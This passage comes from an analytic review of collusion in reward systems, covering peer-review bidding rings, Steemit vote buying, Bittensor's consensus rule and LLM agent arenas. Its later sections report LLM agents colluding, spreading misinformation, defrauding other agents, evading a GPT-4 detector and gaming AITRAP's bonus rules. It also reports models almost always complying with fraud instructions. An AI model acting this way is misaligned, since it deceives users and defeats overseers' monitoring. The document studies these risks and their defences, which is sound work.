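Xing and Brian argue that random assignment also makes it harder for partners to police each other. An author whose partner doesn't receive her paper can't tell whether he failed to bid or bid and was unlucky. If bids succeed 67% of the time, she can end the partnership after three failures in a row, because a partner who always bids has only a 4% chance of missing her paper three times. If bids succeed 31% of the time, she has to wait for seven failures to keep the chance of wrongly dropping him below 10%.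 By their formula, he profits from no longer bidding if she waits for more than five.

The argument is sound, but the conclusion that no rule would work depends on the 10% limit. A reviewer who accepted a 16% chance of dropping a faithful partner could end the partnership after five failures. A conference would also have to publish its cap, since partners who don't know that assignments are random may not realise how often honest bids fail.

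Abolishing bids wouldn't solve the problem either. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* shows that colluders can also manipulate the text scores.

#### Finding the rings

Detection doesn't change the assignments unless organisers act on it, but acting on false alarms can harm honest reviewers. Xing and Brian's best result came from searching for 2-cycles among pairs that hid their bids. The search found 23% of the colluders, but 47% of the reviewers it flagged were honest. That detection rate is well above the 7.9% at which collusion collapsed in the simulation, but the 7.9% threshold assumes that every detection leads to a penalty. Organisers can't fairly punish reviewers using a test that is wrong about almost half the people it flags, so they would need further evidence.

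The number of false alarms grows with the size of the conference. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest reviewers would flag about 1,400 people in a committee of 28,000 if almost all were honest. In *CABAL*, one test caught 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) found that colluders could obtain up to 30% of one another's papers without being detected, and concluded that existing tools couldn't reliably find rings from bids alone.

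Looking at results as well as bids may work better. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) proposes testing how much a suspected group changes the outcome, based on the auction rule in which winners pay for the losses their presence causes others. Organisers could then stop suspected members from reviewing related borderline papers, which would do less harm than a ban if the suspicion were wrong. Combining records from several conferences would provide more evidence about each reviewer and make it harder for partners to hide a favour by returning it at another conference.

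## Paid voting on Steemit and Bittensor

Steemit, a blogging site, and Bittensor, a marketplace for AI services, both pay their curators in digital currency. Each keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and anyone can open as many accounts as they like. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) reports 1.12 million active Steemit accounts in data up to August 2018. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports 121,567 wallets, or currency accounts, on Bittensor by February 2025.

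If every account had one vote, a single owner could win any contest with sybils. Both networks therefore weight votes by stake, the amount of currency a participant has locked up in the system. An owner who splits 1,000 tokens among ten accounts has the same total weight as before. Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues note in *A Puff of Steem* (2018) that this can make sybil attacks impossible. Weighting votes by stake also gives the richest participants the most influence, whatever their judgement.

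### How Steemit divided its daily pool

Steemit users got voting weight by locking up STEEM, the site's currency. Unlocking it took 13 weeks, so voters stood to lose money if the price fell. Each full-strength vote used about 2% of a user's voting power, and 20% came back every day, enough for about ten such votes.

A post collected votes for seven days and then received a share of the pool in proportion to the votes' total weight. In August 2018 the pool was about 53,800 STEEM a day, worth roughly $135,000 at that year's typical price. The author received 75% of the post's payout, and its voters shared the other 25%.

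Early voters received more of that quarter. If a post already had votes of weight v, a curator who added weight w received this fraction of the curators' share, where T is the post's final total:

(√(v+w) - √v) / √T.

With four voters of equal weight, the first received 50% of the voters' reward and the last 13%. This split was meant to reward people who spotted a good post before others. However, anyone who voted in the first 30 minutes gave up part of their share to the author. Someone who voted after one minute kept only a thirtieth of it.

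Li and Palanisamy found that voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared and again at 1,803 seconds, just after the 30-minute penalty ended. Nobody can read a post in six seconds, so the earliest curators were probably following a timing strategy or voting with software. Some may have been voting for their own posts, in which case they lost nothing to the penalty, because the author received whatever the curator gave up.

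### What a vote for oneself was worth

Suppose a holder has 1% of the voting weight and everyone uses all their votes. If she votes only for her own posts, she receives 1% of the pool, or 538 STEEM a day, even if the posts are worthless. Three quarters of this is her author's reward and the rest is her curator's reward. If she votes only for other people's posts, she earns an average curator's reward of about 134 STEEM a day. Honest voting therefore costs her about 404 STEEM a day.

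Honest voting may also benefit her, because good posts may attract users and raise the price of the currency. But all holders share that gain, and she receives only 1% of it. For her to break even, each STEEM she sends to good posts must raise the total value of everyone's holdings by 75 STEEM. For a holder with share s, the required rise is 0.75/s STEEM.

The table assumes that all holders have equal stakes and that the pool stays the same size. Its last column uses the 50/50 split between authors and curators that Steemit introduced in 2019.

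| Number of equal holders | Daily gain from self-voting over honest voting | Rise in total value needed per STEEM, 75/25 split | The same, 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,035 STEEM | 7.5 STEEM | 5 STEEM |
| 100 | 404 STEEM | 75 STEEM | 50 STEEM |
| 10,000 | 4 STEEM | 7,500 STEEM | 5,000 STEEM |

As more holders join, each gains less from self-voting, but what each personally gains from honest voting shrinks much faster. Ten holders might vote honestly to protect the value of their currency, but almost nobody in a group of ten thousand would do so for that reason alone.

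A holder with little stake may not think 4 STEEM is worth writing posts to vote for. She could still trade votes with a friend, which earns both of them as much as self-voting would, or lend her stake to someone who will use it for profit.

Growth also leaves each voter with more posts to judge. Kiayias and colleagues modelled a site like Steemit and proved that, with equal stakes and honest voters, it can always rank up to 70 posts correctly. A voter casting ten full-strength votes a day can cover 70 posts in seven days. With more posts or unequal stakes, the site can put the wrong post first. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often this would happen.

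They also simulated 100 honest voters, 100 posts and up to 100 selfish voters who supported only one worthless post. Above a certain number of selfish voters, adding a few more severely damaged the ranking. This happened because honest voters in the simulation liked each ordinary post by a random amount between 0 and 1, so nearly all of these posts collected the equivalent of 43 to 57 full votes. The worthless post would therefore stay near the bottom with 40 selfish supporters and reach the top with 60. The change is more abrupt in a larger group because the honest totals lie closer together relative to their size. With 10,000 honest voters, the worthless post would go from last to first as selfish votes rose from about 4,900 to 5,100.

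### Bought and rented votes

Selling votes is an easy way to profit from stake without writing anything. Suppose a bot with 1% of the voting weight spends a day's votes on one customer's posts. The posts earn 538 STEEM, of which about 404 goes to the customer as author and 134 to the bot as curator. If the customer pays 380 STEEM for the votes, she gains 24 and the bot receives 514 in total, regardless of the quality of the posts.

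A reviewer who does someone a favour has to trust that person to return it. Vote sellers took payment in advance, and the public ledger showed whether they then voted, so a seller who cheated risked losing customers. Buyers and sellers didn't need to know each other, and one bot could serve thousands of people.

Li and Palanisamy searched for vote sales in 18.2 million currency transfers made between March 2016 and August 2018. They counted a transfer as suspicious if its message contained only a link to a post by the sender, and the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication. They found 2.9 million such transfers, or 16.17% of the total. The busiest seller earned nearly $1 million from 113,068 of these trades, or about $9 per trade.

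A payment, a link and a matching vote are good evidence of a sale, but the 16% figure is a share of transfers, not of votes or rewards. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so bought votes were a small fraction by number. They probably made up a larger share of total voting weight, because the bots controlled a lot of stake, but Li and Palanisamy don't report how much of the reward pool the bots directed. Their count also misses sales paid for in other currencies, self-votes and unpaid vote trades.

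The bots rented much of their stake. Steemit let holders delegate voting weight to another account without giving up ownership, and large holders delegated theirs to bots in return for regular payments. The biggest supplier earned more than $1.5 million. Renting lets a bot direct a large share of the reward pool while owning little of the currency, so the bot loses little if bad posts devalue it.

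Large holders also strongly influenced who could change the rules. Steemit's users elected 21 operators, called witnesses, in votes weighted by stake, and a large majority of the witnesses had to accept any change. Of the top 20 witnesses, 19 had the support of at least two of the three most powerful voters. According to Li and Palanisamy, the biggest supplier of rented stake also controlled one of the leading accounts in these elections.

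Buterin (2019), in *On Collusion*, identified self-voting, rule by the rich and bribery as problems on Bihu, a Chinese site that, like Steemit, rewarded posts with digital currency. These problems are therefore not specific to Steemit's formulas.

### The designers' replies and the 2019 rules

According to *This Quote from the Steem Whitepaper is Very Relevant*, Steem's white paper held that eliminating abuse was impossible and should not be the goal, provided that abuse did not undermine the incentive to do real work. It also held that even successful cheats helped to distribute the currency. This standard is reasonable if cheating stays limited, but the arithmetic above suggests that cheating becomes more attractive relative to honest voting as the site grows.

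The white paper's other remedy was the downvote, which reduces a post's reward. *A Comment Thread* quotes the white paper's claim that many small holders could cancel the rewards of a colluding group, and that large holders had more to gain from doing so than from voting for themselves. The claim is more plausible for large holders, because cancelled rewards return to the shared pool. If a downvote cancels 100 STEEM, a holder with 20% of the weight gets back about 20 STEEM, while one with 0.01% gets back about 0.01 STEEM. Downvoting also used up voting power that could have earned a curator's reward.

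Steemit's upgrade of 27 August 2019 made three main changes to the rules. According to Steemit's *HF21*, the aim was to make self-voting and bots less profitable than finding good posts.

First, authors and curators now split a post's reward equally. A holder with 1% of the weight who voted honestly gave up half of 538 STEEM instead of three quarters, which reduced the advantage of self-voting by a third. A vote seller and a customer could still collect the whole 538 between them. The change made honest voting pay more, partly at the expense of honest authors. Steemit also moved 10% of all newly issued currency from the reward pool to a fund for projects. Since *The Updated Steem White Paper* puts the original pool at 75% of new currency, the authors' share fell from about 56% of new currency to 32.5%.

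Second, each user received free downvotes worth a quarter of their voting power. If all honest holders used them, they could cancel the self-votes of a group with up to 20% of the stake. But they still had to find the offending posts and risk retaliation, and anyone could also use free downvotes against honest authors.

The third change altered how votes turned into money. Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* predicted that posts earning more than 20 STEEM would receive more than before and posts earning less would receive less. This made it less profitable to spread self-votes over many obscure posts. It also gave small holders a reason to combine their votes on one post, which a bot could arrange. Smartsteem, a service that sold votes, announced in *The Future* that it would raise its minimum purchase in response.

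A ban on self-voting would have been easy to evade, so Steemit didn't impose one. As a commenter on Steemit's announcement pointed out, a holder can move stake to another account and vote from there. Under stake-weighted voting, sybil accounts don't add votes, but they can still hide who benefits from them.

Li and Palanisamy's data end a year before the upgrade, so they cannot show whether it reduced vote buying.

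### How Bittensor discounts unusual scores

Bittensor's designers cite Steemit as a network where self-voting may go unchecked, and they built an automatic penalty for self-voting into Bittensor. Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as translation. Miners do the work and validators score it. Other currency holders can lend their stake to a validator for a share of its earnings. In the system that Lui and Sun studied, 41% of new currency went to miners, 41% to validators and those who lent them stake, and 18% to the subnet's creator.

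Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the rule that turns validators' scores into miners' pay. Each miner's benchmark is the highest score for which validators with at least half the stake gave that score or a higher one. The rule lowers any score above the benchmark to the benchmark. The miner's rating is the average of the resulting scores, weighted by stake, and its pay depends on how that rating compares with other miners' ratings.

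Suppose validator A owns a mediocre miner and gives it 0.9. A has 40% of the stake. Validators B and C have 30% each and give the miner 0.2 and 0.1. Only A supports a score above 0.2, so the rule cuts A's score to 0.2, and the rating is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Without the cut, the rating would have been 0.45. But if A had 55% of the stake, B 25% and C 20%, A's own score would become the benchmark and the rating would rise to 0.565.

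Validators also lose pay for exaggerating. Each validator's share of the validators' reward for a miner is proportional to its stake multiplied by the score it gave. In the first example, A would get 80% of that reward if its original score counted, but the full penalty reduces this to 47%. The rule also averages these shares over time, with new scores counting for 10% each round, so a validator cannot profit much from a sudden change.

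This rule handles small cheats much better than Steemit does. A validator with 1% of the stake gains nothing by giving its own worthless miner a high score if all the others give it zero. The danger is that a coalition could gather enough stake to set the benchmark itself. The rule would then cut honest validators' scores whenever they rated a good miner higher than the coalition did.

### Copying other validators' scores

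A validator can avoid the work of testing miners by copying the scores that other validators have published. Since the rule favours scores close to the consensus, a copier can earn nearly as much as a validator that does the tests.

Adding validators makes copying more attractive. Suppose validators share 1,000 tokens a day equally, testing costs each of them 2 tokens, and copiers lose 5% of their pay because their scores are slightly out of date. With ten validators, copying saves 2 tokens and loses 5, so testing is better. With a hundred, copying still saves 2 tokens but loses only half a token. Large validators lose more from outdated scores, so concentrated stake may encourage testing even though it makes collusion easier.

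Copying also weakens the protection against collusion, because the benchmark depends on validators judging independently. If 60 of 64 validators copy, the scores contain at most four independent judgements. A dishonest validator with 10% of the stake cannot set the benchmark alone, but it can if validators with another 40% copy it.

Bittensor has tried to reward validators who discover good miners before other validators do. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* describes a feature that ties a validator's pay more closely to the performance of the miners it supports. It also mentions a companion feature, Commit Reveal, in which validators submit hidden scores and reveal them later, so validators who copy others see only old scores. This should work best when miners' performance changes often, because otherwise the old scores are still accurate.

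A newer version of the consensus rule, Yuma 3, lets validators start building a claim on a promising miner's rewards before other validators recognise the miner, according to the *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide*. This addresses a weakness of the original rule, which treated an honest validator with an unusual opinion much like a colluder. All subnets can use Yuma 3, but it has to be switched on for each one (*Yuma Consensus v3 (available for all subnets)*).

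Bittensor's *Implementation of the Yuma Consensus Epoch*, last edited in January 2026, still describes stake-weighted consensus as the way to calculate miners' ratings and validators' claims. According to Bittensor's documentation, the default threshold is half the stake, and scores above the benchmark receive the full penalty by default.

### Collusion without a majority

A validator can collude with miners by taking payments from them or by running some of them itself. If it has a minority of the stake, the consensus rule limits its gain from colluding but does not eliminate it. In the example above, C could raise the score it gives from 0.1 to 0.2 in return for a bribe without triggering the penalty. Such favours are easier to hide when honest validators disagree more with each other.

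Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, in which a coalition scored itself as highly as it liked. Rewards added to each side's stake, so a coalition whose share of the rewards exceeded its share of the stake would slowly gain voting weight. Bittensor calculated how much of the useful work honest holders with 60% of the stake had to do to keep that share.

| Typical variation in scores, relative to the average | Useful work honest holders had to provide |
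|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 73% |

According to Bittensor's documentation, attackers with 40% of the stake who do 30% of the useful work could eventually gain a majority at the highest variation in the table. The documentation also reports that real variation is usually between 20% and 40%, so this is not an extreme case. The attackers would still have to do a lot of genuine work, which makes the attack expensive.

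Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A lower threshold lets smaller coalitions set the benchmark. A 60% threshold gives no protection when honest holders have less than 60% of the stake, even if they do all the useful work. Weakening the penalty also means honest holders must do more of the useful work to keep their share. With no penalty for validators, they had to do 78% of it instead of 73%.

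### How few wallets control a subnet

These guarantees depend on honest participants holding most of the stake, so it matters how many wallets a coalition would need for a majority. Lui and Sun, who work at another decentralised AI company, FLock.io, examined all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51%.

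These percentages fall as miners with almost no stake join a subnet, but those miners don't affect how hard this kind of attack is. Ten wallets with a majority of the stake are 1% of a subnet with 1,000 wallets and 0.1% of one with 10,000. An attacker has to recruit ten wallets in both, so the larger subnet is no easier to take over, even though its percentage is lower.

Lui and Sun also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the wallets' squared shares. The index is 1 if one wallet holds everything and 1/n if n wallets hold equal amounts. The median across subnets was 0.089, equivalent to about 11 equal holders, six of whom would have a majority.

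Stake tended to be less concentrated in larger subnets, with a correlation of -0.67 between the number of wallets and the concentration index. Growth may therefore make collusion harder on Bittensor if newcomers bring their own stake. However, in some subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, fewer than 1% of wallets still held a majority of the stake. Older subnets were also less concentrated, so age may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

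Lui and Sun measured how few wallets could collude, but they did not measure how many actually did. The number of wallets may also differ from the number of people involved. One owner may control several wallets, which makes the true concentration higher than the wallet count implies. But a validator's stake may belong to many backers, who could withdraw it if they noticed misconduct.

They also argue that Bittensor pays for stake more than for quality. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with a figure called trust. This is weak evidence, because trust measures how much of a miner's score remains after the consensus rule cuts it. A miner can have perfect trust even if every validator agrees that it is terrible. Higher rewards may also explain the higher stake, since miners who earn more can accumulate more of it.

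Bittensor introduced an upgrade called Dynamic TAO the day after Lui and Sun's data end. Previously, the 64 largest validators decided how much currency each subnet received. The upgrade replaced their decision with a valuation based on stake. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to affect concentration, so their figures may not describe Bittensor in 2026.

One proposal to make a takeover harder is to ignore the part of any wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In the published calculations, this cap raised the proportion of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. The calculations assume that large holders would not respond by opening more wallets. If the cap were 100 tokens, someone with 1,000 could split them among ten wallets and keep their full weight.

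Their milder alternatives have the same problem. If the network weighted each wallet's vote by the square root of its stake, a wallet with 100 tokens would have a weight of 10, but four wallets with 25 tokens each would have a combined weight of 20. Any rule that gives large holders less weight per token rewards them for splitting their stake, unless the network can tell which wallets belong to the same owner.

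## Language-model agents on platforms that rank and reward them

AITRAP is an online arena where language-model agents earn credits by adding to one another's reasoning. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, examined its first nine days, from 16 to 25 October 2026. The arena had 22 seats for agents, each running a different model. The agents made about 96,000 contributions in total.

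Lei Zhenbing created and runs AITRAP, and he introduced the rule changes that the paper evaluates. He and Lei Chang did not register their predictions in advance, and they revised some while the data came in. The paper has not had formal peer review, and the "public peer review" it describes took place on AITRAP's own message board. Lei Zhenbing states that he operates none of the seats, but he made several contributions through one of them to test the reward rules. The model that helped him draft the paper has the same identifier as that seat, and a seat called agentglm had one of the two highest scores.

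### Credits, tax and challenges

Each contribution builds on an earlier one. An agent earns 100 credits for deepening a line of reasoning, 50 for rebuilding one, and 40 for branching off from one or merging lines. The creator of the earlier contribution also receives a fee worth 9% of that reward.

A daily tax takes 25% of an agent's first 200 credits, 50% of the next 200 and 75% of the rest. The tax should reduce the advantage of the highest earners, but an owner can pay less by spreading earnings across several seats. One seat that earns 600 credits in a day keeps 300, while three seats that earn 200 each keep 450 in total. Bittensor's proposed limits on large holders had the same weakness.

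The first time someone continues a contribution, its creator gets back 90% of the tax on it. The creator seems to get this refund even for continuing its own contribution, since one of Lei Zhenbing's tests apparently triggered a refund that way.

Any agent can publish a claim, and any other agent can challenge it at any time by staking credits. The platform recorded about 54 outcomes, or one for every 1,800 contributions. About 50 were mass withdrawals, which Lei and Lei suspect the platform's own software carried out. In three other cases an agent conceded, and in one an agent submitted a corrected claim. These records are too limited to show whether the threat of a challenge keeps agents honest.

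### The tenfold bonus

On 21 October, AITRAP announced that continuing a line of reasoning at a depth of four or more would earn ten times the usual reward. At least one contribution had received the bonus the day before. Lei and Lei found that a qualifying contribution typically earned 285 credits instead of 100, or 2.85 times as much. That total includes 5 credits that the platform recorded but did not pay, so the actual multiple was 2.8.

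The bonus itself is 180 credits, which the platform's code calculates as nine times a starting reward of 20. An agent that started with 20 would end up with 200, ten times as much. But the contributions that Lei and Lei list started with 100. This mismatch explains why the bonus fell short of tenfold. The platform's safeguards determine whether an agent gets it at all, and they impose four conditions:

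- The agent has not continued the same contribution before.
- Nobody else has continued it either.
- The earlier contribution deepened a line of reasoning, is at a depth of at least four, and came from another seat.
- It was its creator's first attempt to deepen the contribution before it.

These conditions stop an agent from collecting the bonus by continuing its own work. But an agent that continues its own work uses up the first continuation, so no other agent can earn the bonus for that work. Lei and Lei suggest paying the bonus for the first continuation by a different seat, even if the creator has already continued the work.

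Neither version stops two seats from working together, even if they have the same owner. If they take turns deepening the same line, every step is a first continuation of the other seat's work, and every step beyond the first few meets all four conditions. A seat that makes two such contributions a day would keep 290 credits after tax, compared with 150 without the bonus. The paper is inconsistent about whether the bonus goes to the agent that continues the work or to the one that created it, but two seats taking turns would both collect it either way.

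Lei and Lei do not report whether anyone tried this. A few contributions met all four conditions and still received no bonus, so there may be a fifth condition that prevents it. Oddly, they could not identify this condition, even though one of them runs the platform.

### Two rule changes in two days

AITRAP introduced its current tax on 19 October. The old rates had risen from 0% through 50% and 95% to 98%. On 21 October, it raised the reward for merging from 10 credits to 40, for rebuilding from 10 to 50, and for the third and later branches from the same contribution from 5 to 20. The same update changed the software that selected actions for some agents. Until then, that software had favored deepening by design.

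Lei and Lei measured each seat's share of the total activity score, which is based on credits after tax, refunds and bonuses. The top four seats held 97.2% on 19 October and 49.4% on 25 October. If seats that reportedly share an owner count as one, the 25 October figure is 56.7%.

These figures can't show which change caused the fall, because all the changes happened within two days and no seats stayed under the old rules. The tax alone is an unlikely cause, since it became lighter for the highest earners and heavier for the lowest. The new software may have had a large effect, but that would not show agents responding to rewards, because agents will behave differently if the program controlling them stops favouring one action, even if every reward stays the same.

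The timing is also suspicious. The top four's share was already about 49–50% on 22 October, roughly 25 hours after the second update, and it barely moved afterwards. If scores only accumulate, the total must have nearly doubled in three days, with almost all of the increase going to other seats, and then the shift stopped. A change in how the platform calculated scores would explain this more simply. Lei and Lei do not rule that out and did not keep the leaderboard from 19 October.

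Most of the redistribution took place among the leading seats. The top ten held at least 97.2% before the changes, since the top four alone held that much, and 92–93% afterward. The other twelve seats' share therefore rose from at most 2.8% to 7–8%.

A high score also did not require many contributions. One seat scored 7,782 from eight contributions, while another scored 178 from 3,533. Agents had continued one contribution about 5,960 times, and its score was close to that number, so scores seem to depend heavily on how often others build on an agent's work. A group could raise its members' scores by continuing each other's work, without improving the reasoning.

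Lei and Lei also report a significant fall in recorded events per contribution, from 7.36 to 7.07. But the number was falling at least as fast before the rule changes, so the fall is not evidence that the changes had an effect.

AITRAP could test its next change by applying it to a random half of the problems. Agents might move to the half with better rewards, which would exaggerate the difference, but other events during the test would affect both halves. The test should run for longer than a few days because agents may keep old habits. Cahyono found that pairs went on approving each other's work after the reward for it had ended. It would also help to keep the other rules fixed until the test ends. On 25 October, AITRAP announced another change, a ranking based on five measures.

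### Bursts of activity on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is much larger than AITRAP. Agents post, comment and vote, and they earn a reputation score called karma. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents almost never voted posts down and that karma had little connection to quality. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) takes a more favourable view because agents with more karma tend to have more followers, with a correlation of 0.43. But follower count is another measure of popularity, so the findings are compatible.

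*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed 11,874 Moltbook agents for 30 days. It classed engagement as coordinated if enough agents acted on the same new post within a short time. Posts with coordinated engagement had about six times as much early interaction as similar posts without it, and appeared about 3.4 times as often in the sampled feeds.

The first result follows largely from the definition, since a post counts as coordinated only if it gets a burst of early interaction. The second is more informative, but an interesting post could get a burst of comments and reach a prominent place without any coordination. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they measured an association and had no confirmed cases of manipulation to check their labels against.

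*Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a clearer case. The same post, a line of code for claiming a digital token called CLAW, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The posts scored only 1.3 on average, but whoever ran the accounts probably wanted tokens rather than votes. The study found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of 27,270 agents, which is probably an overestimate because the signs included replying to oneself.

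### A coalition with instructions to mislead

Researchers can measure the effect of collusion more directly by creating a coalition themselves. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, most of them running on a small Qwen model. They prompted the malicious agents to spread misinformation as widely as possible and told them that the recommendation system favoured posts that were recent, matched a user's interests, or came from accounts the user followed.

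Likes were not on that list, but they could still influence readers. In one illustration, malicious agents vote for a false post and comment that many people believe it, which persuades ordinary agents that it is true. The researchers measured only the ordinary agents' reactions, to avoid counting this fake support as success.

They built a similar simulation of an online shop, in which dishonest buyers posted false reviews to help dishonest sellers. One of these buyers bought baby toys from an honest seller and gave them one star, calling them unsafe.

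In both simulations, coalitions without a leader did more harm than those in which a leader assigned the tasks. The leaderless agents could still recognise one another's posts, and they shared written lessons about what had worked. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference in harm to the leaderless agents' more varied behaviour. The leader may also have assigned tasks poorly, so a more capable model might reverse the result.

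The researchers then varied the size of leaderless coalitions from 1 to 100 agents while holding the coalition's total activity constant. A lone malicious agent slightly reduced the spread of misinformation. Coalitions of more than ten increased it substantially, although each additional agent made less difference. The researchers suggest that the recommendation system kept showing the lone agent the kind of post it already preferred, so the agent neglected other kinds.

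The network's structure may also explain this. Any two accounts had a 10% chance of being connected, so one malicious account was connected to about 10% of ordinary users. Ten malicious accounts would together be connected to about 65% of them, and fifty to more than 99%. An eleventh account therefore adds much more reach than a fifty-first. This differs from the tipping points in Han and colleagues' game because the malicious agents here were instructed to collude and did not need to expect others to join.

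#### Warnings and bans

Halfway through some runs, the researchers put a warning on every malicious post. Misinformation then spread more slowly, and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped rising. The malicious agents responded by writing many more new posts and wording them more carefully. These results are a best case, since a real platform would miss some malicious posts and flag some honest ones.

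In other runs, GPT-4 periodically examined the agents' behaviour and removed those it judged malicious. Its average accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. A detector that called every agent honest would be right 90% of the time when 100 of 1,000 are malicious, so the proportion of malicious agents caught is a more useful measure. That proportion also fell as the remaining malicious agents learned to imitate ordinary users.

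### Ten fraudsters or a hundred

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used a similar simulation to study financial fraud. Malicious agents posted scams, contacted ordinary agents privately and tried to persuade them to send money. The main experiments had 10 fraudsters and 100 ordinary agents.

Fraudsters running DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents when they could share information and plan privately, and 17% when they could not. Some of their cooperation resembled the trade in favours among reviewers. One fraudster asked a partner to promote its advertisement for a dating coach and offered to promote the partner's next scam in return.

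The recommendation system helped them too. Each new comment refreshed a post's timestamp, so the system treated the post as recent and showed it again. DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters wrote 1,548 comments, against 193 for GPT-4o fraudsters, which defrauded only 4% of their targets. But activity alone was not enough, since Qwen-2.5-72B fraudsters wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters, though far fewer comments, and defrauded 2% of their targets.

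Ren, Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of agents, using DeepSeek-V3 for the fraudsters. The first three rows of the table come from one experiment and the last two from another. The numbers of victims were calculated from the reported percentages.

| Fraudsters | Ordinary agents | Share defrauded | Victims | Victims per fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 12% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 200 | 7.5% | 15 | 1.5 |
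| 10 | 500 | 1.4% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 18% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 16.5% | 165 | 1.7 |

With ten fraudsters, increasing the number of ordinary agents from 100 to 200 reduced the share of them who were defrauded but not the number. The fraudsters may have been able to handle only a dozen or so victims. With 500 ordinary agents, the number of victims also fell, perhaps because scams were harder to notice among so many other posts.

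When the numbers of fraudsters and targets both grew tenfold, the share of targets defrauded ended up about the same. The larger coalition started more slowly, having defrauded 7.4% of its targets by the halfway point, compared with 13% for the smaller one. A hundred fraudsters therefore defrauded about ten times as many agents as ten did, but each was no more effective. The experiment did not vary the number of fraudsters alone, so it does not show what happens when more of them pursue the same 100 agents.

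Small differences in these results may be due to chance. The paper reports 11%, 12% and 15% for what appears to be the same DeepSeek-V3 experiment. Warning labels reduced the share from 15% to 10%, a drop barely larger than that variation. The effects were clearer for banning suspicious accounts, which reduced the share to 3%, and for encouraging all ordinary agents to warn one another, which reduced it to 2%. When fraudsters could learn from earlier bans, the detector caught about 75% of them instead of 90%, but it still banned no ordinary agents.

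### Told to collude or paid to

Like Zhou and colleagues' simulated conference, these simulations can show how much damage a coalition might do and which defences might stop it, but not how often agents would form one. The prompts gave the agents their goal and told them how many partners they had. The response to bans was also partly scripted, since the prompt in the misinformation study told the surviving agents to examine the banned agents' behaviour and avoid anything similar.

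The instructions do test whether models refuse to take part. In the fraud study, almost all of them complied. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but among the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at only 0.3%.

Nakamura and colleagues distinguish between how much the prompt tells an agent to favour a coalition and how much the agent's behaviour suggests that it does. Collusion is unprompted if agents favour the coalition without being told to, as when Shi and colleagues' agents approved unchecked work to earn points. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* also reports behaviour resembling collusion that emerged from the agents' interactions. Experiments that don't tell agents to collude are better evidence that a reward can lead them to do so, although the amount of collusion may depend on the reward and model.

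The simulated shop could be adapted into an experiment of this kind. Its honest and dishonest sellers already had the same goal of earning the most money, but its dishonest buyers were told to help dishonest sellers. The buyer that gave the baby toys one star had also been reminded to leave a low rating and a bad comment. Researchers could remove these instructions, pay buyers a commission on a seller's sales, and see whether buyers still post false reviews.

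On live platforms, agents respond to rewards that the researchers did not invent, but their owners may also have told them what to do. The 136 names that posted the CLAW code could have belonged to separate agents, each trying to earn tokens, or to one person with a script. AITRAP could remove this uncertainty by running some seats itself and prompting them only to earn credits. It could then add these seats a few at a time and check whether they start continuing one another's work more often than its quality justifies.
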